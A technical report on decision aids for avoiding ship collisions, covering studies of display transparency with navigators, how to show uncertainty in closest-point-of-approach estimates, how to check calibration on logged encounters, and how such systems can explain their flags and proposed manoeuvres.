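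An AIS symbol without a radar echo is harder to interpret because it may be a false ship or a real boat that reflects radar poorly. The label "AIS only" is accurate in both cases, and the flag should remain until the officer has checked.

Not all of these changes need a sound. Collision and lost-target warnings triggered by AIS already made up most of the radar alarms that Motz and Baldauf counted. For a distant ship that is no threat, a change of symbol is probably enough. An audible alert makes more sense when the aid has already flagged the ship or when the ship's last known track leads close to own ship.

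### Whether more information helps

#### The experiment with 34 navigators

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) tested the layers with 34 navigators. The navigators interpreted information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings, in 16 traffic situations with two levels of complexity. Four levels of transparency varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

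More transparency improved situation awareness without increasing mental workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions.

Complex traffic generally reduced the navigators' awareness, increased their workload and slowed their comprehension, regardless of how much the display showed. The exception was level 2 awareness (understanding what is going on). With enough transparency, the navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic. This supports showing the analysis in crowded waters, where officers have the most trouble working out why the aid flagged a particular ship. But officers may also have less time to read there, and the researchers advise caution in using transparency where time is critical.

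Some of the gain is expected, because people are likely to understand a system's reasoning better when they can read it on the screen. This is useful to a supervisor, who may still not notice when the reasoning is wrong. The workload result may also be too favourable for a crewed bridge, where the officer would read the extra layers while keeping a look-out and answering the radio.

The review of 17 earlier studies in van de Merwe's thesis gives some support from other kinds of work. His slides quote its conclusion that transparency looked promising for operators' performance, with no added mental workload, when people supervised automation or responded to its proposals. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports mixed results from three experiments on plant operation. Transparency helped in the two where automation worked on individual components,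 but did not produce the same benefits in the third, where automation took over whole procedures and had its own separate displays. A display that helps an officer interpret a risk score may therefore be less helpful once the same product is steering the ship.

#### Madsen's simulator experiments

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues found more mixed results in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025). They designed layers of labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured awareness by pausing the simulator to ask questions, as Müller-Plath and colleagues had done.

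The layers did not improve awareness equally at all three levels. Participants preferred layers that supported level 3, foreseeing what will happen. They also tended towards passive decision-making.

That passivity can be interpreted in at least two ways. Participants may have stopped judging the traffic for themselves because the display made the system look competent, or they may have understood its plan, agreed with it and seen no need to act. Less intervention is not always a bad sign, since some of the deck officers in the simulated Norwegian fjord had taken over needlessly. But *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (Madsen, 2024), a slide presentation, lists among its findings that navigators refrained from intervening when they should have. To distinguish good restraint from complacency, researchers need to include some wrong plans and count how often people let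 them proceed.

The two research groups' results are compatible. Van de Merwe and colleagues asked people to interpret what a system displayed, whereas Madsen and colleagues had participants handle an encounter in a bridge simulator. Reading about the system in the simulator left less time to watch the other ships, which could explain why some forms of awareness did not improve. An officer of the watch has to divide attention in the same way.

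#### Seven students and a suggested route

A 2023 pilot, *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, shows what people miss when a display gives them only the decision. The seven participants were final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years' experience at sea. Madsen and colleagues told them they were in a remote operation centre, in charge of eight ships run by an AI system. In fact, an experienced navigator had planned the manoeuvres beforehand.

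When the system raised a flag, the student went to a simulated bridge, where one of the two ECDIS screens showed a suggested route as a dotted red line. The student had at least 60 seconds to assess the situation before a manoeuvre was necessary, and the autopilot would follow the suggested route unless the student intervened. Each student completed eight scenarios. In four of them, the suggested route would not have caused a collision, but a better one was available.

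Afterwards, the students rated the system by marking a line from 0 to 100 percent:

| Question | Average rating |
|---|---|
| How accurate were the suggestions? | 60% |
| How reliable was the system? | 61% |
| How comfortable would you be relying on it for critical decisions? | 44% |
| How easy was it to understand how the system arrived at its suggestion? | 59% |
| How well did you understand how it built its awareness of the situation? | 40% |
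| How important is it to understand the reasoning? | 87% |

When the traffic was simple, the students could usually work out the reason for a route from the COLREGs. They found this much harder when the system had to account for more than one ship. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard and the students thought the route would pass ahead of both, but it passed behind the first and then turned to port to leave more room for the second. The line showed where own ship would go, but the students could not see where the other ships would be at each point along it.

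All seven students asked for a way to run the manoeuvre forward in time. Four wanted to know which COLREG rule the system had applied and why it considered the manoeuvre correct, three wanted to see which ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of priority. When the questionnaire suggested that the system should show how it built its awareness, every student agreed. The requests they made when drawing and describing a better display are stronger evidence of what they found missing, because agreeing with a suggestion takes little effort.

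The pilot had no comparison group that received more information, and the paper does not report how often the students accepted the poorer routes. The pilot gives designers good reasons to add a forward view and mark the relevant ships, but it cannot show that these changes would have improved decisions.

### Defaults and detail on request

The best-supported addition to a bare score is a view of what the software expects to happen. The students asked for one, the navigators who tried AIM valued this view most, and Madsen, in a set of slides, calls the system's projection the most important element. A predicted track is also quick to read. The screen should show it by default for any flagged ship, and the officer should be able to run the encounter forward when there is time.

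The system's reasoning is better suited to being shown on request, since it slows comprehension. Four officers tested the explanations designed by Jose and colleagues and found them very valuable in encounters with several vessels, but the explanations could also increase workload. The researchers suggest showing them on demand or only in certain scenarios.

| Where | Information |
|---|---|
| On screen by default | Flagged ships with CPA, TCPA and predicted track; the expected result of any suggested manoeuvre; any data fault that affects a flagged ship |
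| One step away | Type of encounter, rule applied, other ships that limit the manoeuvre, forward view of the encounter |
| Two steps away | Sensors used, age of the data, differences between sensors |
| Training, manual and a reference page | Factors the system never considers |

None of these experiments tested this arrangement with officers of the watch, so it is a starting point for trials.

The display shows data faults by default because an officer who doesn't suspect a fault is unlikely to ask about one. Van de Merwe and colleagues put sensor status last in their order, which works well while the sensors are working. When a sensor fails, the officer needs a warning on the main screen, next to the affected score. An officer could miss a small code in a corner of the traffic display, as happened with the letters "DR" on the Royal Majesty.

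Warning early can reduce the conflict between detail and speed. In the crossing example, an aid that flags the target 20 minutes before the closest point of approach gives the officer time to open the analysis. The students in the pilot might have had only a minute. Jose and colleagues' software simulates the encounter ahead of time so it can present an explanation before the system has to turn. An aid could do the same in complex traffic, but show only the essentials when a danger appears late.

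If passivity is a concern, the owner could also have the aid flag a ship immediately but show its suggested manoeuvre only when the officer asks. The officer would then be more likely to make a plan first and use the suggestion to check it, as the navigators did with AIM. This would delay an officer who has no plan, so the aid should show the suggestion automatically when little time remains.

Officers also need a way to act on what they learn. Van de Merwe lists lack of control as one of the limits of transparency. An officer who has confirmed by compass that a target's AIS position is false should be able to exclude it from the score. Otherwise the aid will keep using data the officer knows to be wrong, and the officer will have good reason to ignore the score.

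## Showing uncertainty in the score

To produce the risk score of 0.66 in the crossing example, the software treats the radar's measurements as exact. It also assumes that the target will hold its course, that the echo really is a ship, and that the traffic resembles what the developers tested it on. Any of these assumptions can fail without the others, and the officer needs a different response each time:

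| Uncertainty | How the maker can estimate it | What the officer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Known sensor errors, carried through the CPA calculation | Let the track settle, take compass bearings |
| What the other ship will do | Recorded tracks from the same waters | Call by radio, or turn early enough to leave room either way |
| Detection and classification | Tests on known objects at different ranges and in different weather | Look with binoculars, adjust the radar |
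| Unfamiliar conditions | Limits of the tests, and software that compares current data with the training data | Set the score aside and rely on look-out, compass and radar |

A single confidence figure covering all four would not tell the officer which response to choose.

### Measurement error

The radar in the crossing example gives the target's course as 270°. The table shows what happens if the true course is slightly different and every other measurement is right. The risk score uses the first set of invented bounds from the opening section.

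| Target's true course | CPA (nautical miles) | TCPA (minutes) | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 265° | 0.78 | 20.2 | 0.63 |
| 268° | 0.63 | 20.7 | 0.65 |
| 270° | 0.52 | 21.1 | 0.66 |
| 272° | 0.42 | 21.5 | 0.65 |
| 275° | 0.26 | 22.2 | 0.63 |

The ships have the same speed, so an error in the target's course turns its track relative to own ship by half as much. At 6 miles, each degree of that turn moves the CPA by about 0.1 miles. A course error of 2° either way therefore puts the CPA between 0.42 and 0.63 miles, and one of 5° puts it between 0.26 and 0.78. Both ranges include 0.5 miles, so if that is the limit, the target could pass inside or outside it.

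The risk score hardly changes, although the largest CPA in the table is three times the smallest. The grade for distance is capped at 1, so it stops rising once the CPA is below 0.5 miles. The closer passes also happen slightly later, which lowers the grade for time. Showing the uncertainty as "0.63 to 0.66" would be badly misleading, so the display should give the range in miles.

After three minutes of steady tracking, IMO's radar standard allows an error of up to 5° in a target's course and 0.3 miles in its CPA, according to *Verification of the accuracy requirements for relative course and closest point* (Juszkiewicz, 2016). After one minute, the tolerance for CPA is 1 mile, so a reading of 0.52 miles at that stage gives the officer very little information. A radar should meet these tolerances 95 percent of the time. They are minimum requirements, and a good radar may do better.

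Juszkiewicz also found that the tolerances are not always consistent. The standard allows an error of 3° in the target's course relative to own ship. In his simulations, a 3° error matched the 0.3-mile tolerance for CPA at an average range of about 5.7 miles. At 12 miles, the same 3° can cause a CPA error of more than 0.6 miles. A maker who applied one fixed CPA margin at every range would understate the uncertainty for distant ships.

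Software can instead draw thousands of possible positions and velocities from the known sensor errors, calculate the CPA for each, and show the range that contains 95 percent of the results. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with 10,000 samples from a simulated crossing. A check based on the best estimates showed no risk of collision, but 19 percent of the samples led to one. A worst-case check, which counted any velocity that could cause a collision under some permitted error, gave a figure of 53 percent.

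In a further comparison of five encounters, the worst-case check gave a risk of about 100 percent every time, even when only 2 percent of the samples in one encounter led to a collision. An aid that flagged every ship that could come too close would probably flag most of the traffic.

Dietrich and colleagues also warn against calculating the ranges for CPA and TCPA separately, because this loses the connection between them. In the table above, the closest pass comes latest. Separate ranges of "0.26 to 0.78 miles" and "20 to 22 minutes" would wrongly suggest that the ships could pass 0.26 miles apart in 20 minutes.

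### What the other ship will do

Better sensors cannot remove this uncertainty, because the other ship's officer may not have decided what to do yet. Software can only estimate it from what ships have done in similar situations.

In *Probabilistic Ship Trajectory Forecasting using Transformer Models on AIS Data*, Schöller (2026) trained models to predict a range of future ship positions in confined waters. The training used quantile loss, which penalises errors in one direction more than in the other. For example, to learn a limit that 97.5 percent of outcomes fall below, it penalises a guess that is too low 39 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The models also received maps of where other vessels had gone nearby, which helped them predict movements that the ship's own recent track gave no sign of.

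A single range can still mislead when the other ship could take distinct routes. As *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) points out, incomplete observations and alternative choices can lead to several plausible futures. If a ferry may continue west or turn north for its berth, the average is a north-westerly track that it will not follow. The display should draw both tracks so that the officer can look for a turn that is safe in either case.

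### Whether the object is there, and what it is

A camera's software usually attaches a confidence value to each object it detects, but this value is not necessarily the chance that the object is real. In one image in *Visual Trajectory Prediction of Vessels for Inland Navigation* (2025), a general-purpose detector gave its highest confidence values to a fishing rod and a small island instead of a vessel. A detector trained on ships should do better, but its maker still has to show how often it is right.

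Classification errors can change who has to give way. If a power-driven ship approaches from port, own ship normally holds its course, but it has to keep clear if that vessel is engaged in fishing. An officer who can see that the classification is uncertain knows to check for the lights or shapes of a fishing vessel.

The error rate also depends on the image and the task. According to *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), software can sometimes locate an object only 5 pixels across in a satellite image with high confidence, whereas one report found that identifying a face takes about 32 pixels. A camera may detect a boat long before it can identify its type, so detection and identification need separate error rates.

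Radar makers already have to give this kind of information. IMO's standard bases its minimum detection ranges on the target appearing in at least 8 out of 10 scans, with a false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. The manual should state how much detection worsens in light rain, heavy rain and two sea states. A buyer can ask a camera maker for the same information about small boats at night.

### Conditions outside those tested

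A maker's accuracy figures apply only to the conditions the system was designed for, called its operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese sign. At sea, a system developed on summer traffic in a Norwegian fjord might encounter a fishing fleet in fog off Korea.

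A low confidence figure is not a reliable warning of this, because confidence can be high even for situations absent from the training data. The maker can use two better methods. The simpler one is to list the tested limits, such as visibility, sea state, own ship's speed and number of targets, and warn the officer when conditions fall outside them. The other is out-of-distribution detection, which uses software to estimate whether current data differ from the training data. It can catch combinations that nobody thought to list, but it can also miss some or raise false alarms.

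*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) tested software of this kind, which predicts a vessel's future state and whether that state will be unfamiliar, so that the shipmaster can act beforehand. The software outperformed two alternatives in most scenarios, but its performance varied with the vessel and the amount of noise in the data. The researchers have not yet tested it on operational data from industrial vessels. An owner should therefore ask for tests on a similar type of ship.

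If a warning reads only "outside tested conditions", the officer has to guess which parts of the display still work. A more useful warning would be "Heavy rain: camera not tested. Score unavailable. Radar CPA still shown." Existing flags should stay on the screen. If the condition continues, a steady indication is enough, because a repeated alarm would soon annoy the officer.

The system should also log how long these warnings last. If one stays on for most of the winter, the system does not suit the ship's trade, even if it is accurate in summer.

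### Three ways to show the same encounter

The table compares three displays of the crossing example, with a CPA limit of 0.5 miles and a possible course error of 5° either way. The percentage is based on three assumptions: the course error is the only error, it follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with 95 percent of errors within 5°, and neither ship alters course or speed.

| Display | What the officer sees | Main weakness |
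|---|---|---|
| Single colour | Green, because 0.52 is above 0.5 | The officer cannot see how close the ship is to the limit |
| Confidence percentage | "57% confident that CPA is at least 0.5 miles" | The officer cannot see how close the ships could pass |
| Range on the chart | A band from 0.3 to 0.8 miles astern, partly inside a 0.5-mile circle around own ship | The band takes up space, and the officer may treat its edges as firm limits |

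The colour is the quickest to read. But a shift of less than half a degree in the radar's estimate of the target's course is enough to turn it red, so it could flicker from one update to the next. The maker could prevent this by delaying the change, but the officer would still not know that the other colour was almost as likely to be right.

The percentage shows the officer that the ships are almost as likely to cross the limit as not. If the limit is somewhat arbitrary, though, the chance of crossing it matters less than how close the ships might come. An officer might accept a 43 percent chance of passing at 0.48 miles but not the same chance of passing at 0.1 miles.

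The range shows the distances directly and lets the officer compare manoeuvres. If own ship turns 30° to starboard at once, the same 5° error gives a CPA between 0.78 and 1.30 miles. The whole range is then outside the circle, so the officer can see that the course error is unimportant. A 20° turn gives 0.26 to 0.78 miles, the same range as before the turn, but own ship passes behind the target instead of ahead.

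The band has to show whether the target passes ahead or astern of own ship. Target courses of 275° and 285° both give a CPA of 0.26 miles, but the target passes astern in one case and ahead in the other. A band that includes both courses also includes a collision course between them, which a plain range of distances would not show.

People can misread a range as well. *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (2020) describes how people see no risk outside the cone on a hurricane forecast, although the cone covers only 66 percent of possible tracks. In the *Where Are You?* experiments, non-experts assumed they were at the centre of the area where they might be, whether the map showed that area as a circle or as a faded symbol. Changing the graphics may not be enough, so officers need training on what the range covers.

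Research on navigational charts offers some guidance on showing uncertainty. *Innovative Approaches to Support Precision Navigation*, from CCOM, a mapping centre at the University of New Hampshire, describes displays that account for depth uncertainty when marking safe and unsafe areas, so the mariner doesn't have to calculate it. Kastrisios's *Subjective & Objective Evaluation of Data Quality Visualization Methods on Navigational Charts* compares textures and colours for marking the quality of chart data. Its results agree with earlier work that recommends textures for showing uncertainty across an area. A textured band would also leave colour free to show the level of risk.

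On balance, the range is the best choice for showing measurement error, provided the display draws it only for flagged or selected ships. No experiment with officers of the watch has compared these three displays, so this preference is based on the geometry and on studies of other tasks.

### What "80% confident" refers to

A confidence figure has no clear meaning until the maker names the event. The same measurements in the crossing example support all of these figures, under the same assumptions as before:

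| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| CPA is at least 0.5 miles | 57% |
| CPA is within 0.2 miles of the 0.52 shown | 87% |
| CPA is at least 0.25 miles | 98% |

Officers might reasonably take "80% confident" to mean an 80 percent chance of a collision, or of avoiding one. It might also mean that the object is probably a ferry, or that the recommended turn is probably the one an expert would choose. A supplier could truthfully use the phrase in its advertising for any of these meanings.

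The label should therefore give the event, the time period and any condition, for example "80% chance of passing within 0.5 miles in the next 20 minutes if neither ship alters". This is too long to show in a chart symbol, but the officer could open it from the symbol. The officer also needs to know whether the figure allows for the other ship turning, because a forecast that includes likely turns can differ greatly from one that assumes a steady course.

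### Checking calibration on logged encounters

A probability is calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. Of the encounters the system gives a 20 percent chance of a close pass, about 20 percent should end in one. Similarly, the actual CPA should fall inside a 95 percent range 95 percent of the time.

An owner or maker can check this from a ship's logs:

1. Choose the event and how far ahead to predict it, such as a CPA below 0.5 miles predicted 15 minutes ahead.
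2. Take one prediction from each encounter. Software that updates every few seconds makes hundreds of similar predictions about the same two ships, and counting them all would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.
3. Group the encounters by predicted probability.
4. Compare the average prediction in each group with how often the event happened.

With invented numbers, the result for 2,000 encounters might be:

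| Predicted chance | Encounters | Average prediction | Close passes expected | Close passes observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 1,600 | 3% | 48 | 64 | 4% |
| 10–30% | 250 | 20% | 50 | 55 | 22% |
| 30–60% | 100 | 45% | 45 | 44 | 44% |
| Over 60% | 50 | 80% | 40 | 30 | 60% |
| Total | 2,000 | 9% | 183 | 193 | 10% |

The predicted and actual totals agree well, but the highest predictions do not match the outcomes. When the software predicted an 80 percent chance of a close pass, one happened only 60 percent of the time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large in 50 encounters. The software may overestimate high risks, or officers may have seen the danger and turned away.

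Leaving out encounters in which a ship turned does not solve this problem, because officers are more likely to hold course when a pass looks safe. A better check is to use the track up to the moment before the first manoeuvre to calculate what the CPA would have been if both ships had kept their course and speed. The ships are closer by then, so the measurements are more accurate. This tests how well the software handles measurement error, but not how well it predicts the other ship's decisions.

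Calibration alone is not enough. Software that gave every encounter in the table a 10 percent chance would be almost perfectly calibrated but no use to the officer. The buyer should also check that the software gives clearly higher probabilities to the encounters that end in a close pass than to the others.

#### Why rare events are hard to check

The encounters that matter most have the least data. If the software predicts a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing within 0.1 miles, this should happen about twice in 2,000 such encounters. Even if it never happens, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 670. To measure a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 20 percent either way, the maker would need about 100,000 encounters.

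Simulated encounters can fill part of this gap, but only if they include realistic sensor faults and human behaviour. Makers can also pool logs from many ships, although this can hide differences between them. Suppose a 95 percent range contains the true CPA 97 percent of the time in open water but only 77 percent of the time in a strait. If nine in ten encounters are in open water, the combined figure is 95 percent.

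Splitting the results by situation helps reveal such differences. *Reliability comparison of vessel trajectory prediction models via Probability of Detection* (2025) groups its results for about 2,600 test sequences from the Rhine by whether a vessel was meeting others, overtaking or being overtaken.

#### Correcting a range that is too narrow

If a range proves too narrow, the maker can often correct it with conformal prediction. This method measures how far the predictions missed on data not used in training, then adjusts the ranges to contain the chosen share of outcomes. In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026), which concerns road vehicles, regions meant to contain 95 percent of outcomes contained close to that share after the correction. The correction only holds in conditions similar to those in the data it was based on, so a maker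 who used data from open water would need to repeat it for a strait.

### What experiments with uncertainty displays found

The clearest evidence of a benefit at sea comes from a submarine study. In *Visualizing Uncertainty*, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues (2014) tested 15 qualified US Navy officers on a simulator. A submarine's passive sonar gives the direction of another vessel but not its range, course or speed, so several estimates of these are usually possible. Each officer had to decide when the estimate was good enough to fire a torpedo, once with the uncertainty drawn on the displays and once with it listed in a table.

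The officers hit the target 80 percent of the time with the drawn version and 62 percent with the table. They took an average of 582 seconds with the drawn version and 695 with the table, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gain in accuracy came from the non-experts, who taught subjects other than the tactics needed for the task, while the display made no difference to the experts. With the drawn version, the non-experts hit the target 75 percent of the time, not far below the experts' 84 percent.

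These figures need some caution. The paper reports 37 hits and misses, although 15 officers working on two problems each should have produced 30. The drawn display contained more information than the table. Every officer saw uncertainty in some form, so the study cannot show whether displaying it is better than leaving it out. The problems involved only one other vessel, and Kirschenbaum and colleagues note that several uncertain areas could overlap on a crowded screen.

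*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) found that showing a decision aid's current confidence helped pilots make decisions. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The pilots who saw these changes had fewer stalls caused by ice and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

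This contrasts with the Caskade experiment, in which a confidence figure that barely varied had no detectable effect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also found no benefit from showing confidence information. One possible reason is that a pilot can see that a response to ice isn't working and try another, whereas Caskade's users chose one turn per encounter.

In *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), experienced air traffic operators who saw the uncertainty in each aircraft's position and track rated more aircraft as hostile or suspect and gave them higher priority. They needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification, but were no more accurate. The study was small, with 22 people in total. The researchers suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake. On a ship, the same tendency would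 fit Rule 7, but it could also lead to unnecessary turns that complicate matters for other vessels.

Adding information to a display has sometimes made it less useful. A review by DST Group, an Australian defence research agency, describes a task in which people identified targets less well when a symbol showing uncertainty also had a written confidence label. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), another review from the same agency, covers experiments with people who supervised robots and unmanned vehicles. In one, people correctly accepted the system's advice 87 percent of the time when they saw its reasons, and 89 percent when they also saw its uncertainty. In another, showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

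### Slower decisions and distrust

The experiments give little sign that showing uncertainty slows people down, a concern that may lead some designers to leave it out. The air traffic operators took no longer when uncertainty was shown, and Bhaskara found no effect on response time in the studies that measured it. But none of the participants was also keeping a look-out from a ship's bridge.

Officers may be slower when they are unsure what another ship will do, whatever the display shows. In *Cognitive Demands of Collision Avoidance in Simulated Ship Control*, people used a radar simulator for 100 six-minute trials. When other vessels broke the rules, participants had to monitor the traffic more closely and delay their own response. A display that draws the other ship's likely courses might save some of this effort.

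The more serious danger is that officers will wait for the uncertainty to shrink. In the crossing example, the same 5° error gives a CPA between 0.26 and 0.78 miles at the start, 0.34 and 0.71 after six minutes, and 0.41 and 0.63 after twelve. The range still includes the 0.5-mile limit when the ships are only 2.6 miles apart. Rule 8 requires action in ample time, so an officer who waits for a clear answer may break it. The display should show what turning now would achieve, as well as how uncertain the CPA is on the present course.

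Showing uncertainty could also make officers distrust the aid. The evidence is mixed. One study in Bhaskara's review found that trust rose only when the display included uncertainty, while another found no such gain. In the helicopter experiment from *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, people choosing between equally good landing sites tended to avoid the uncertain one, even if it meant landing farther away. Uncertainty did not make their choices less accurate. An officer might similarly ignore a useful flag because its uncertainty range is wide.

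Hiding the uncertainty can do more harm when the aid is wrong. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions, and nine of the pilots had no aid. Accurate information helped the pilots with an aid, but inaccurate information made them do worse than the pilots without one. Their performance fell most when the aid told them what to do instead of describing the ice. The study did not test whether showing uncertainty would have prevented this, but McGuirl and Sarter's results suggest that it can help pilots recover from a poor first response.

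Officers' distrust is sometimes justified. If a 95 percent range contains the true CPA only 77 percent of the time in a strait, officers should rely on the range less there, and the maker should widen it before asking them to trust it more.

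## Giving the reason for a flag

An officer may know that the target in the crossing example will pass 0.3 to 0.8 miles away but not why the aid flagged it. The CPA may be below a limit, or the software may have classified the target as a tanker or predicted that it would turn. The officer would check each of these reasons differently.

The reason shown also has to be the actual reason for the flag. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the calculation that produced the result. Suppose an aid flags a ship because it predicts a turn, but the screen gives the CPA as the reason. The officer checks the CPA on the radar, finds that it is correct, and never questions the predicted turn. If the screen had given no reason, the officer might have looked further.

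Makers can produce reasons in several ways:

| Type of explanation | What the officer might see in the crossing example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | "Crossing, target to starboard: give way under Rule 15" | If-then rules that the software applied |
| Contrast | "30° to starboard passes at 1.0 mile, present course at 0.5" | Costs that the planner compared |
| Danger and attention | The target in red, other ships in grey | Values inside a learned model |
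| Importance scores | "Distance 50%, time 50%" | The effect of each input on the result |
| Conversation | An answer to a typed or spoken question | A language model, which may have no access to the calculation |

### Rules the officer already knows

El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues propose writing the COLREGs as a logic program, a set of if-then statements that software applies to the facts of an encounter. For the crossing example, a simple version might run like this:

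1. Both ships are power-driven and their courses cross.
2. The target is on own ship's starboard side.
3. There is a risk of collision.
4. Own ship must therefore give way under Rule 15.

Fidelity is high because the software can print the steps it used to reach the advice. An officer who disagrees can also find the step that is wrong. For example, if the target is engaged in fishing, the mistake is in step 1.

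Step 3 is the hard one because the COLREGs leave much of the judgement about risk to the officer, and a programmer has to replace that judgement with a test. If the test is a learned risk score, the printed reason explains everything except how the system judged the risk, which is what the officer most needs to understand. Rule 15 also does not specify whether own ship should turn 30° or 60°, so the rules alone cannot fully explain a suggested manoeuvre.

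Still, a rule is quick to take in. Pharmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that people prefer simple two-way classifications to continuous ones. If so, "passes behind" or "passes ahead" should be easier to use than a trade-off between distance and efficiency. They consider this argument plausible, but earlier work on transparency had apparently not tested it.

### Comparing the manoeuvre with an alternative

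People who ask why something happened often want to know why it happened instead of something else. Jose and colleagues designed their contrastive explanations to answer this kind of question. The software compares the planner's chosen manoeuvre with an alternative and gives one advantage of the planner's choice.

The planner picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost. In a situation S, the explanation may use only the costs on which the chosen manoeuvre does better:

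F_exp = { f : f(S, chosen) < f(S, alternative) }

From these, the software names the cost with the largest gain. Here is a case with invented numbers and only three costs:

| Cost | Chosen manoeuvre | Alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Change of course | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 14 | 9 |

The software leaves out the change of course because the chosen manoeuvre does worse on it. It names the risk of collision because a gain of 7 is larger than a gain of 4.

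An officer can't interpret a collision cost of 2, so the software replaces it with the closest point of approach (CPA). It replaces a rule cost with the number of the COLREG rule, and a course or speed cost with the size of the change. It then inserts the result into a prewritten sentence.

The officer sees two comparisons, one with the original route and one with an alternative such as turning to port or slowing down. The software selects the best-scoring alternative of the kind requested. In the trial, the researchers chose the kind for each encounter.

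The same turn can have different correct explanations, depending on the alternative it is compared with. In the crossing example, a 30° turn to starboard gives a CPA of about 1.0 mile, against 0.5 if own ship holds its course, so the software could give the greater distance as the reason for turning. A 30° turn to port would give about 2 miles, so to explain choosing starboard over port, the software would have to give another reason, probably Rule 15.

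#### What one named cost leaves out

These explanations have good fidelity because the software takes the costs directly from the planner. But naming only one cost leaves out a good deal. In the case above, the officer does not learn that the alternative also breaks a rule.

The officer also cannot see how close the decision was. If the costs for changing course were 13 and 3 instead of 3 and 1, the totals would be 15 and 16. The planner would then score the two manoeuvres almost equally, but the explanation would be the same.

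The named reason also depends on how the maker weights the costs. If the maker doubled the weight of the rule cost, the gain on it would rise from 4 to 8, and the software would name the rule instead of the risk of collision, even though the traffic and the chosen manoeuvre had not changed. A maker could deal with all three problems by letting the officer open the full list of gains and the two totals.

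#### The trial with four officers

The four participants held, or had held, certificates for senior deck officers. Each watched videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind, and decided whether to accept the manoeuvre proposed in each. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposals, including all eight in the first two encounters.

In the third encounter, two ships approached head-on, and three of the four officers declined the proposal. They wanted to talk to the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that breaks a COLREG rule. The fourth accepted the proposal, partly because of the comparison with an alternative.

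A better explanation would probably not have changed the three officers' minds. The planner did not account for what a radio call might achieve, and the simulated ships kept straight on whatever happened. The officers could understand the proposal and still object to it because of something the planner left out. Jose and colleagues did not score the decisions, so it is unclear whether the three officers or the fourth judged the encounter better.

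In a questionnaire, the officers generally rated the explanations useful for understanding the system, but they were less certain that they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. The display lacked some things a navigator would expect, such as radar plotting tools and a camera view.

Their comments also suggest when an explanation is worth showing. One officer paid little attention to it in the first encounter because the track on the screen was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. A third comment was that comparisons may be more valuable on large vessels, because they respond slowly and a poor choice is harder to correct.

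Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. This seems sensible, since the most useful comparison is with the manoeuvre the officer has in mind. Choosing takes time, though, so one officer suggested that the system offer a first alternative that the supervisor could change.

The trial had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations changed any decision. The researchers also warn that some of the enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

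### Danger and attention in a learned model

The planner is fairly easy to explain because its designers wrote down each cost, whereas software that learns to avoid collisions by trial and error has no such list. *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Yoshioka and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a learned model that produces values a person can inspect.

The model has two neural networks. The actor chooses the rudder angle, and the critic estimates how good the results of an action will be. Critics of this type normally give one value for the whole situation, but this one gives a separate value for each nearby ship and another for progress towards the destination. A poor value for a ship indicates danger from that ship.

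The actor also gives each ship an attention value, which determines how much that ship's data contribute to the choice of rudder angle. The attention values always add up to 1. To show which ships the model is trying to avoid, the researchers multiply the two:

intention = danger value × attention

An example with invented numbers, using a danger scale from 0 to 1, shows why they need both:

| Ship | Danger | Attention | Intention |
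|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing target | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Ship moving away | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Ship overtaking | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The ship moving away looks nearly as important as the crossing target when judged by attention alone. If it were the only ship nearby, its attention value would be 1 no matter how harmless it was. In one of the simulations, for example, an overtaking ship received almost all the attention after the danger had passed.

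The fidelity of the product of attention and danger values is harder to judge than that of a planner's costs, because only the attention values are part of the calculation that sets the rudder. The danger values are a separate assessment of the situation by the critic, which helped train the actor but does not steer.

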